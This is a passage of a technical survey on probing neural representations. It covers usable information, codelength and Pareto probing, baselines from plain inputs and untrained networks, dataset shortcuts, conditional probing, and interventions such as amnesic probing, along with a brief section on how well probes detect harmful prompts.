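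In the earlier XOR example, a representation that stores only *a* and *b* gives an MLP 1 bit of usable information about the answer and a linear probe none. If the base model then computes the answer and stores it as a third activation, the linear probe also gets 1 bit, although the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Decrypting a message likewise increases the usable information for someone who can only read plain text.

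Xu and colleagues also show that usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. They prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information that shrinks as the data grow and is tighter for simpler families of probes.

Under this definition, the choice of probe becomes part of the claim. Hewitt and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about how the representation stores the property. Choosing a linear family of probes, for example, expresses the hypothesis that a weighted sum is enough to recover the property. They cite Hewitt and Manning's more specific hypothesis that, after a linear transformation, the squared distances between word vectors match the distances between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Later researchers replaced ordinary distance with distance in a curved space, which may fit better. Hewitt and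 colleagues recommend choosing the family for reasons outside the theory, and deliberately don't say which one is correct.

Usable information takes no account of how many labels it takes to find the best probe in the family. In the example of four words with coin-toss labels, a linear probe could store each word's label in its own weight. The vectors therefore provide 1 bit of linearly usable information about the labels, the most possible, although the base model knew nothing about them. Codelength does register the memorization, because Alice has to send four coin tosses at full price before the labels become predictable. The two measures thus have different blind spots:

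| What the probe does | Linearly usable information | Codelength with an MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| recalls an arbitrary label for each of many words | high | long |
| computes XOR from two activations | none | short |
| reads XOR from one activation | high | short |

Usable information with a linear family separates the last two cases, and codelength separates the first from the others. Hewitt and colleagues therefore call the two approaches complementary. They add that a researcher using codelength still has to choose a family, because Alice and Bob must agree on what kind of probe to train.

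Neither measure counts computing time directly. An RSA secret key is only a few thousand bits long, so Alice could send Bob the key and then the topics of a million encrypted documents in relatively few bits. In practice, the measured codelength would still be long, because nobody could train an ordinary probe to decrypt the documents. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines epiplexity as the length of the program that gives the shortest total code for some data while running within a set time. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with that much computing time can find. Uniformly random data have almost none, because a very short program describes them as well as any other.

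### Accuracy against complexity

A researcher can report both accuracy and complexity instead of choosing one probe or combining the two measures into one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. They keep the probes that no other probe beats on both measures. These probes form the Pareto frontier, a curve showing the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. They summarize the curve by the area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, but advise against reporting that number without the curve.

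For linear probes, they measured complexity by the size or rank of the weight matrix. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels among tokens and measured how accurately each type of probe could learn them. They tested the probes on the training examples, so this accuracy measures the capacity to memorize, unlike accuracy on new examples after the same shuffling.

On parts of speech, when they used linear probes and measured the size of the weights, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. It would be odd to conclude that BERT knows less grammar than a list of words. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, since simply looking up each word's tag in the training data gives 83 to 87 per cent accuracy in these languages. They then tried dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the parent of every word and so recover the whole grammatical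 tree. These are the hypervolumes, with complexity measured by shuffling:

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One-hot | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Random vectors | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

BERT now has a clear lead in every language except Marathi. If one representation gives higher accuracy at every level of probe complexity, its lead can't be due to a convenient choice of probe size. The result still depends on how the researcher measures complexity, which Pimentel and colleagues call a "very open problem". Every point on the curve is also the accuracy of a trained probe, so the curve doesn't show what that probe learned from its labels.

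### Readouts that nobody trains on the task

Since the problem starts with labels, some researchers have tried to read properties out without training a probe on labels. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) does this for grammar. BERT learned to predict hidden words, so the method hides one word and measures how much BERT's prediction of it depends on each of the other words. Doing this for each word gives a score for every pair. A standard algorithm can then find the tree with the highest total score that links all the words. Other researchers take the scores from BERT's attention weights.

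Belinkov calls such methods parameter-free probes and recommends them where possible. They have no weights to store labels in. The labels can still influence the result if, for instance, researchers try all 144 of BERT's attention heads and report the one that best matches the annotated trees. But choosing one of 144 heads conveys only about 7 bits, far too little to store a list of words and their tags.

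Parameter-free probes only partly address the worry that the readout does the calculation. Belinkov notes that the parsing algorithm might count towards the probe's complexity. The algorithm produces a tree even from meaningless scores, so getting a tree is no evidence about BERT. The tree is evidence only to the extent that it matches the annotated trees better than one built by a simple rule, such as linking each word to the next. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because BERT may represent grammar in a form that these scores don't capture.

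Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, instead construct linear probes from a theory of how networks store structure. They suppose that a network represents "the actor will see the chef" as fillers in roles, with "actor" as subject, "see" as verb and "chef" as object. Each filler and role has its own vector. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a grid, and under the theory, the network's representation is a linear transformation of the sum of these grids.

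They first trained an encoder to reproduce a network's representations from lists of fillers and roles, then derived a probe from that encoder. To find the subject of a sentence, the probe undoes the encoder's linear transformation as far as possible, extracts the filler in the subject role and compares it with the known fillers. These steps are all linear, so together they give the weights of an ordinary linear probe that was never trained to predict subjects.

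Zhang and McCoy tested this on six-number sequences in small networks, and on simple sentences like the one above in six larger models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The sentences used 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones. In some of the small networks, both kinds of linear probe did badly at the same positions. The information was still present, because those networks could produce the whole sequence correctly from the encoder's version of the representation.

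These constructed probes only partly escape the attribution problem. The encoder learned from lists that Zhang and McCoy wrote, which name the subject, verb and object of every training sentence. A trained probe receives the same information as labels. If someone renamed the 77 occupations at random throughout the data, the encoder would fit just as well, and the constructed probe would recover the random names. The probe's success therefore shows that the representations distinguish which word fills which role, but it is no evidence that they group the words in any meaningful way.

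The encoder's task is harder than a probe's, however, because it has to reproduce the whole representation, while a probe can succeed by finding one small part that predicts the label. The encoder accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the three models designed to produce sentence embeddings and more than 60 per cent in the three language models. This is evidence about how these networks arrange information, at least for sentences with such a rigid form, and a probe's accuracy alone could not have provided it.

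## What plain inputs, untrained networks and dataset shortcuts already explain

Researchers often compare a probe's score with guessing, which is a weak baseline because the text or image given to the base model usually makes the property fairly predictable before any network has processed it. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data got 89.9 per cent of part-of-speech tags right on a standard collection of newspaper text. If a probe scored 97 per cent on the same task, only the additional 7 points or so could be evidence about the base model.

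To find out how much of a probe's score required no learning by the base model, a researcher can train the same probe on plain inputs, train it on an untrained network, or test it on data where an easy shortcut no longer works.

### The same probe on plain inputs

The plain input is usually a fixed vector for each word when the probe is on single words, and may be a list of word counts when it is on whole texts. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which probes language models for moral distinctions, requires one of its probes to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 percentage points. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a small language model for categories of word meaning, trains a comparison probe on a few facts about each token, such as its frequency, its length and whether it begins with a space.

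A linear probe sometimes does better on the raw input than on a model's representations of it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated 20,000 cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals, and trained linear probes to predict the figures' positions. They measured success by R², the share of the variance in the positions that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, reached 0.91, but probes on the raw images, shrunk to 32 pixels a side, reached 0.995. Each figure moves within its own lane, so the colours of particular pixels reveal its position. The 0.91 alone is therefore not good evidence that DINOv3 has learned to locate objects.

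Comparing a model's vectors with random ones is a much weaker test. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares BERT's vectors with random vectors of the same size and variance. Random vectors have no connection with the text, so plain word vectors would beat them too. Beating them shows only that BERT's vectors are related to the text.

### Counting only what the baseline lacks

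Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can make a useful representation look worthless. Suppose plain word vectors are enough to determine the tags of 90 words in 100, and a representation is enough to determine only the tags of the other 10. Ignoring lucky guesses, a probe on the word vectors scores 90 and a probe on the representation scores 10, so the subtraction gives −80. But a probe given both would score 100.

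Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to deal with such cases. It works as follows:

1. Train one probe on the baseline and the representation together, joined into one long vector.
2. Train another probe on the baseline joined to a row of zeros.
3. Subtract the performance of the baseline-only probe from that of the probe with both.

In the example this gives 100 − 90 = 10, which is what the representation adds. If *B* is the baseline and performance is measured in bits of usable information, the procedure estimates

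I_V(*R*→*T*|*B*) = H_V(*T*|*B*) − H_V(*T*|*B*,*R*)

For a given family of probes, this is how much further the representation reduces uncertainty about the property after the baseline has reduced it as much as it can.

Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods on ELMo with linear probes, using its plain word vectors as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | First layer, by subtraction | Second layer, by subtraction | First layer, conditional | Second layer, conditional |
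|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the first layer leads the second by 0.04 bits under simple subtraction but by only 0.02 under conditional probing. Both methods subtract the same baseline, so their results differ by what the plain word vector adds for a probe that already has the layer, which is 0.02 bits for the first layer and 0.04 for the second. The second layer has lost more of the information in the plain vector, and this lowers its score under simple subtraction. Conditional probing removes that penalty by giving the probe the plain vector along with the layer.

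Hewitt and Liang had suspected something like this when they found that words are harder to identify from ELMo's second layer. The first layer still has slightly more to offer, so the original ranking survives, though by a much smaller margin. (For sentiment, the first layer does slightly worse with the extra input. An ideal probe would simply ignore input that didn't help, so this is presumably an error of training.)

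Part-of-speech information seems to decay in the later of RoBERTa's twelve layers when measured by subtraction. Conditional probing shows that most of this decay is in information the word vectors already provided, and that information from the context lasts much deeper into the network. The two methods showed the same pattern for named entities and sentiment.

A baseline that includes the plain vectors of neighbouring words, as well as the word's own, could test part of Kunz and Kuhlmann's hypothesis that probes rely on the neighbours' identities. A linear probe on these vectors could add up clues from several neighbours but couldn't work out combinations of them. The representation would therefore still get credit for any combining, although even a network with random weights does some of it.

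### The same probe on an untrained network

Zhang and Bowman probed LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry information forward. They trained some as language models, in both directions like ELMo, and others to translate, predict the next sentence or reproduce their input. For comparison, they left the weights of a network of the same design at their random starting values, between −0.1 and 0.1.

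Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. One task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. The other used 1,327 finer labels, called CCG supertags, which describe how each word can combine with the words around it. They trained the probes on all the labelled sentences, on a tenth of them and on a hundredth. These are the percentages of correct labels, using the best layer above the word vectors:

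| Task | Share of probe data | Most common label for each word | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network is only 3 points behind on part of speech and 8 on supertags. It provides more than half of the trained model's improvement over the most common label, without having learned anything. With a hundredth of the data, it does no better than a list of common labels, while the trained model loses only 2 points on part of speech. (Codelength combines these comparisons in one number.)

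Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing combinations of neighbouring words and their labels. They trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and these probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. If tagging depended only on knowing the exact neighbours, the untrained network should also have been best at tagging. It was not, so they conclude that the trained networks capture real syntax.

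That may go slightly too far. A trained network could lose the exact identity of a neighbouring word but keep more useful information. If "the" and "a" leave similar traces in the next word's vector, what a probe learns about words that follow "the" will also apply to words that follow "a". The probe would then need far fewer examples, as the trained network's probes do. Training would have produced the similarity between the traces, but that similarity would not amount to a representation of nouns and verbs.

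Belinkov and colleagues found that the first layer of translation networks was better for part-of-speech tagging than the second, and suggested that the lower layer specializes in the structure of words. The untrained network casts doubt on this interpretation because its first layer was also better, by 93.8 to 90.3 per cent. At least some of the difference therefore comes from the network's design. Training doesn't always improve tagging either, since networks trained to reproduce their input scored at most 93.1 per cent with all the probe data, slightly below the untrained network.

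A researcher has to decide how much of the network to randomize. Zhang and Bowman randomized everything, including the word vectors. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and their untrained network scored 96.3 per cent on tagging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also keeps the word vectors but randomizes the layers above them 100 times, which shows how much the results vary by chance. In one experiment, which tested how well a linear probe recovers spatial location, the pretrained model's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

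But the random layers had made location harder to read than it was in the word vectors, with R² falling to about 0.38 by the last layer. A pretrained network can therefore beat random layers partly by preserving more of what a probe could already read from the input. For example, a probe recovers the positions of figures from DINOv3 with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.66 from an untrained copy and 0.995 from raw pixels. Comparing DINOv3 with the untrained copy alone would suggest that training had made the positions easier to read than they were in the image.

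The baseline also needs as much tuning as the probe it is compared with. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same fixed penalty on large weights for every probe, and the untrained copy of DINOv3 scored only 0.33. Its activations vary much less than the pretrained network's, so a probe needs larger weights to read them and the penalty hurts it more. When they tuned the penalty separately for each network, the untrained copy's score doubled to 0.66, while the pretrained network's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

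### Why "only linear" is a limited defence

Zhang and Bowman's probes had a hidden layer, but switching to linear probes does not rule out the problem. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, still prefer linear probes as a more faithful test of what a representation already encodes, because a non-linear probe might solve the task independently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise describes linearity as a restriction that limits how far a probe can learn to parse by itself. Yang, Jian and colleagues also tried MLP probes, which scored higher but led to the same conclusions. This suggests that their conclusions don't depend on the choice of probe, but both kinds could have learned the task from the labels.

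*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) gives this defence a mathematical bound. Suppose there are *N* yes-or-no labels, half of them yes, and the probe's weights can store *P* bits. If nothing the probe receives helps to predict the labels, it can beat chance only by storing them. Its training accuracy can then exceed 50 per cent by at most about √(0.35*P*/*N*). A probe that stores 1,000 bits could get no more than about 56 per cent of 100,000 labels right. The paper concludes that if a small probe does much better than this, the model's existing parameters must contain significant information about the labels.

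The bound holds for arbitrary labels, but the conclusion doesn't follow for ordinary ones, because the input also contains information about them. Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the word "not", and the probe receives a list of word counts. A single large weight on the count of "not" gives perfect accuracy on any number of sentences, even though the probe stores very few bits and there is no base model.

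A linear probe on an untrained network can learn non-linear functions of the input. The network's random layers compute non-linear combinations of the input, and the probe learns how to weight them. Together they form an MLP in which only the last layer has been trained. In the XOR example, a linear probe cannot get the answer from *a* and *b* alone, but it usually can if *a* and *b* are first passed through a few hidden units with random weights. Engineers have long built working systems by fixing a random network and training only the readout.

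Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this for random features, which are functions of the input with randomly drawn parameters. To recover *k* properties with a linear probe, it is enough to have

*d* = *kK*²*R*² / (*εδ*)

features. Here *K* limits the size of each feature, *R* measures how complicated the properties are for features of that type, *ε* is the permitted error and *δ* is the permitted chance of failure. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of features. No term in the formula refers to training, so with enough random features, a linear probe will succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

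They tested this in a simulation. They drew pairs of random numbers, scrambled each pair into 256 values using fixed random cosine waves, and fed these values to a network of adjustable width. With random weights, the network allowed a linear probe to recover the original pair almost perfectly once it was about 100 units wide. (The cosine waves are themselves random features, so they had probably done much of the work already.)

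Two smooth numbers are very easy to predict, but for grammar, *R* could be so large that no real network has enough random features. Even in the cartoon scenes, the 768 activations of an untrained DINOv3 were not enough to locate small objects. With the fixed penalty, the R² for the animals' positions was 0.17, compared with 0.87 for the pretrained network, and tuning the penalty did not remove this gap. A linear probe therefore limits what can be learned from the labels, but how much depends on the task and the network, and probing an untrained copy of the network is the obvious way to measure it.

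Untrained networks look much less capable when they are tested without a trained probe. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for features that could be read without one. With randomized weights, none of 175 features passed the threshold in two of the models, and 11 passed in the third.

### Predicting the representation from the property

In the simulation, a probe's accuracy couldn't distinguish a wide untrained network from a trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also ask whether the property accounts for much of what varies in the representation. They propose three diagnostics:

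- **Reverse predictivity:** predict the representation from the property, using the best linear map, and measure the share of the representation's total variance that this explains.
- **Spectral concentration:** find the directions in which the representation varies most, taking as many directions as there are independent properties, and rescale them to equal variance. Then measure how much of their variation the properties explain.
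- **Generalization to new conditions:** train a probe under one set of conditions and test it under another, such as a different style of drawing.

Suppose a representation has 100 activations of equal variance. Two of them store the properties of interest, and the other 98 are unrelated to those properties. A linear probe recovers the properties perfectly, so the ordinary, forward R² is 1. But the properties explain only 2 per cent of the representation's variance, so the reverse R² is 0.02.

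These are the results for the simulated network at a width of 1,024. The researchers trained two versions to report the original pair of numbers, one of them with weight decay:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The reverse scores differ widely even though the forward scores are identical. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because it penalizes the large weights needed to read a faint signal, so training favors a strong one.

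Reverse R² has a ceiling that depends on the network. Twelve positions cannot explain more variance than the twelve directions in which the representation varies most, so it helps to divide the score by the share of the variance in those directions. For the cartoon scenes, the averages over two drawing styles were as follows:

| Measure | Pretrained DINOv3 | Untrained copy | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
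| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Reverse R², as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | not given |
| Correlation in the other drawing style | 0.46 | 0.10 | not given |

Pretraining affects the reverse score much more than the forward one. All six pretrained vision transformers that Kutluozen and colleagues tested had higher reverse scores than their untrained copies. On 20,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained networks reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling, and untrained ones 7 to 11 per cent. The researchers place pretrained networks between a rich set of random features and a representation organized around the properties.

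But relative to its ceiling, the raw pixels' reverse score is higher than the pretrained network's. On another set of images, which show simple coloured shapes on a plain background, the raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84, the untrained copy of DINOv3 0.67 and the pretrained network only 0.11. Position and colour account for most of the variation in these images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. Reverse predictivity scores, like accuracy scores, therefore need to be compared with those of plain inputs.

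The other diagnostics have exceptions too. The untrained copy of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, scored almost as high as the pretrained one in the other drawing style (0.31 against 0.34). An untrained ResNet-50, which is not a transformer, beat its pretrained version in forward R² (0.95 against 0.93) and in the other style (0.46 against 0.27).

The reverse score is best read as a measure of how much of a representation a property takes up, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the base model. A general-purpose vision network has to represent much more than the positions of six figures. Among the three sizes of DINOv3 in the study, the largest had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). Properties that occupy low-variance directions, or lie along curves, also score low even if the network stores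 them faithfully.

### Repeated items in the test data

The comparison with an untrained network can be misleading if a probe can do well on the test data by memorizing its training examples. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels one or two stretches of text from their vectors. In many of these datasets, most test items also occur in the training data. If "Google" is always labeled an organization in training, a probe can label it correctly without using the context.

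One study removed the test items that a probe could have memorized and tested the same probes on the rest. In a standard tagging dataset, this removed 97 per cent of the test words. The study defines the removed items as those with only one label in training, but that can't be right here, because choosing each word's most common tag gives only about 90 per cent accuracy on this kind of text. The figure makes more sense as the share of test words that had the same tag at least once in training. That would leave about 1,600 words, all of them either absent from training or seen there only with other tags.

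The table gives accuracy in per cent. The scores on all words are calculated from the relative falls that the paper reports.

| Probe | Base model | All test words | Remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | BERT | 96.8 | 83.3 |
| Linear | untrained BERT | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| MLP | BERT | 97.1 | 84.3 |
| MLP | untrained BERT | 82.9 | 48.8 |

On words chosen because memorization fails on them, BERT's lead over its untrained copy with an MLP probe grows from 14 points to 35. Some of this growth is built into the method, because a probe that relies on memorization is bound to do badly on these words. BERT's own score of 83 per cent is better evidence, because a list of words and their known tags could not have produced it.

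The lead wasn't as clear on every task. When a linear probe judged whether two words were grammatically linked, RoBERTa scored 63.9 per cent on the remaining items and its untrained copy scored 64.2. With an MLP probe, RoBERTa led by 86.2 to 81.2. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that repeated items largely explain why untrained networks can look as good as trained ones, and that once these items are removed, simple probes may be enough without measures such as codelength.

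### Probes that fail on a new collection

Removing repeated items only deals with a shortcut the researcher already knows about, but testing on a collection from another source can expose others. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes on representations from seven models to predict how well the writer of an essay knew the language. They used 6,049 essays by learners of seven languages, drawn from nine collections. For comparison, they trained a classifier on only the essay's length, average sentence length and average word length.

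They scored predictions by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance, and which punishes large errors more than small ones. They first tested on held-out essays from the same nine collections, then left out each collection in turn and tested on that:

| Test essays | Probes, average | Length measures only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same collections | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
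| From a new collection | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

On a new collection, the average probe was hardly better than the three length measures. Neither larger models nor more flexible probes solved the problem.

A probe could make a good guess at an essay's level without judging the writing, and one likely shortcut is to recognize the language or the topic. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 were at one of two neighbouring levels, A2 or B1, while in one of the English collections, 373 of the 488 essays were at B2 or higher. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned features of the collections rather than a general representation of proficiency. However, some of the fall in performance on new collections may be due to differences in how the essays were rated, which would make even a perfect measure of proficiency agree less well with the new ratings.

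### Harmful requests and alarming words

Developers use probes to detect harmful requests to language models, but these probes can succeed by relying on vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025), as described in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), found that such probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word-count classifiers did just as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

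Tsatsos trained linear probes on four language models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to make vocabulary a poor guide to whether a prompt is safe. Its safe prompts contain the same alarming words as its unsafe ones, so a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) has a counterpart about how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested the probes only on types of prompt that were absent from their training data. He then tested them on prompts from OR-Bench, which includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 that are toxic.

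The table gives the AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. For OR-Bench, it measures how well each classifier separates the toxic prompts from the benign but alarming ones. The last column is the share of those benign prompts that the probe flagged as unsafe at its default threshold.

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
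| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best classifier on the prompt's text | 0.728 | 0.640 | not given |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text classifier by at least 0.15. On OR-Bench, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Tsatsos also tested the probes on 500 ordinary instructions, and they flagged at most 3 per cent. They caught 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts, but also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

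The threshold did not transfer between datasets either. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

Even the probes' clear lead on XSTest may be partly due to vocabulary. The text classifier had to learn about words from a few hundred prompts, so it could treat "person" and "neighbour" as similar only if those prompts showed the similarity. The language models had already learned such similarities from their training text, and the probes could use them. A probe on the average of each model's plain word vectors would have the same advantage but no information about how the words combine in the prompt, so it would be a stricter baseline than counts of words or letters.

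## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can beat all of these baselines and still find something that doesn't affect what the base model does. As Belinkov points out, the model's original task is no longer part of the experiment when researchers train the probe. The probe's score doesn't take the model's output into account.

Suppose a layer has two activations, *a* and *b*, and the rest of the network computes 3*a* + 0*b*. A linear probe can read *b* perfectly, but the network doesn't use *b*, so changing it never changes the output. The probe's score would be the same if the weight on *b* were 3 instead of 0.

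A network can retain information it doesn't use, because the information is in the input and training removes it only if keeping it makes the model worse at its task.

### Properties that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode a property that is useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the tense of the main verb, the experiment ran as follows:

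1. Select the training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is now the same in every example, so it cannot help to tell the three answers apart. Ravichander and colleagues call this a control dataset.
2. Train a model on these pairs.
3. Train another model of the same design on equally many pairs from the full collection, where tense varies.
4. Freeze both models and train the same kind of probe on each, using sentences in both tenses.

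They repeated this with the number (singular or plural) of the main subject and of the direct object. The control datasets had between 43,178 and 102,452 pairs. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences never had that role in its training sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing a label for each word.

The table gives probe accuracy as a percentage, with guessing at 50%. The simplest model adds up word vectors. The others are LSTMs that process the sentence in both directions and then take the average, the maximum or the last of their states.

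| Model | Tense varied | Tense constant | Subject number varied | Subject number constant | Object number varied | Object number constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

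Making the property useless lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial word vectors, a probe for tense on the averaging LSTM scored 61 per cent instead of 82. But even then, holding tense constant made little difference, with the probe scoring 63.1 per cent, against 63.8 when tense varied.

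The control datasets don't remove every reason for a model to represent the property. Even when the main subject's number is held constant, other nouns in the sentence can be plural, and a model may need to represent that. The sentences were also selected automatically, with labels that agreed with the standard ones only 88 to 89 per cent of the time, so the datasets probably contain some exceptions.

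An artificial task avoids both problems. Ravichander and colleagues generated strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and trained an LSTM to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. When they made the LSTM smaller, it did its own task equally well but the probe's accuracy fell, so networks may keep information that their task doesn't require partly because they have spare capacity.

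### Changing the activations

These experiments show that a model can encode a property it doesn't need. To find out whether a particular model uses a particular property, researchers change its activations and see what happens to its output:

1. Train a linear probe at some layer. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations, *ŵ*, scaled to length 1.
2. Run the base model on new inputs as far as that layer.
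3. Either remove the direction, by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*, or shift the activations along it, by replacing *h* with *h* + *αŵ*, where *α* sets the size of the shift.
4. Let the rest of the model run on the changed activations, and measure how its output changes.
5. Do the same with random directions.

In the network that computes 3*a* + 0*b*, removing the direction of *b* does not change the output, while removing the direction of *a* changes it to 0. Researchers also need to remove random directions for comparison, because almost any damage to a network may make it worse, whether or not the damage affects the property the probe finds.

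### Correcting agreement errors

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used this approach on an LSTM language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The choice is hard when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the author of the books writes". Their probes predicted the verb's number from the LSTM's activations at each word.

In sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one, a probe on the memory cell of its upper layer was right 91 per cent of the time on average. The probe was right only 65 per cent of the time when the wrong verb had the higher probability. The probe's accuracy already differed at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared.

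Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened just after the subject. They calculated the probe's error by comparing its prediction with the correct number, changed the activations slightly in the direction that reduced this error, and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence. The percentage of sentences in which it preferred the correct verb rose as follows:

| Sentences | Without intervention | With intervention |
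|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonsense versions | 70.7 | 75.6 |

There were only 41 original sentences, so the first increase amounts to three sentences. The 369 nonsense versions, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical kind, are better evidence, and the increase there was 18 sentences. The intervention had little effect on how well the LSTM predicted words in general.

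The researchers showed that the later steps of the LSTM's computation respond to number in roughly the place where the probe found it. The LSTM did not become better at grammar, because the researchers gave it the correct number in each case. They report no comparison with random changes, but this matters less than it would in a removal experiment, since a random change contains no information about which verb is correct.

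### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. To remove a property, they used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until a probe could hardly beat guessing the most common label.

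They applied it to BERT's final representations, just before the step that turns them into word predictions. With every word visible in the input, BERT normally gets 94 per cent of the words right. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
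|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

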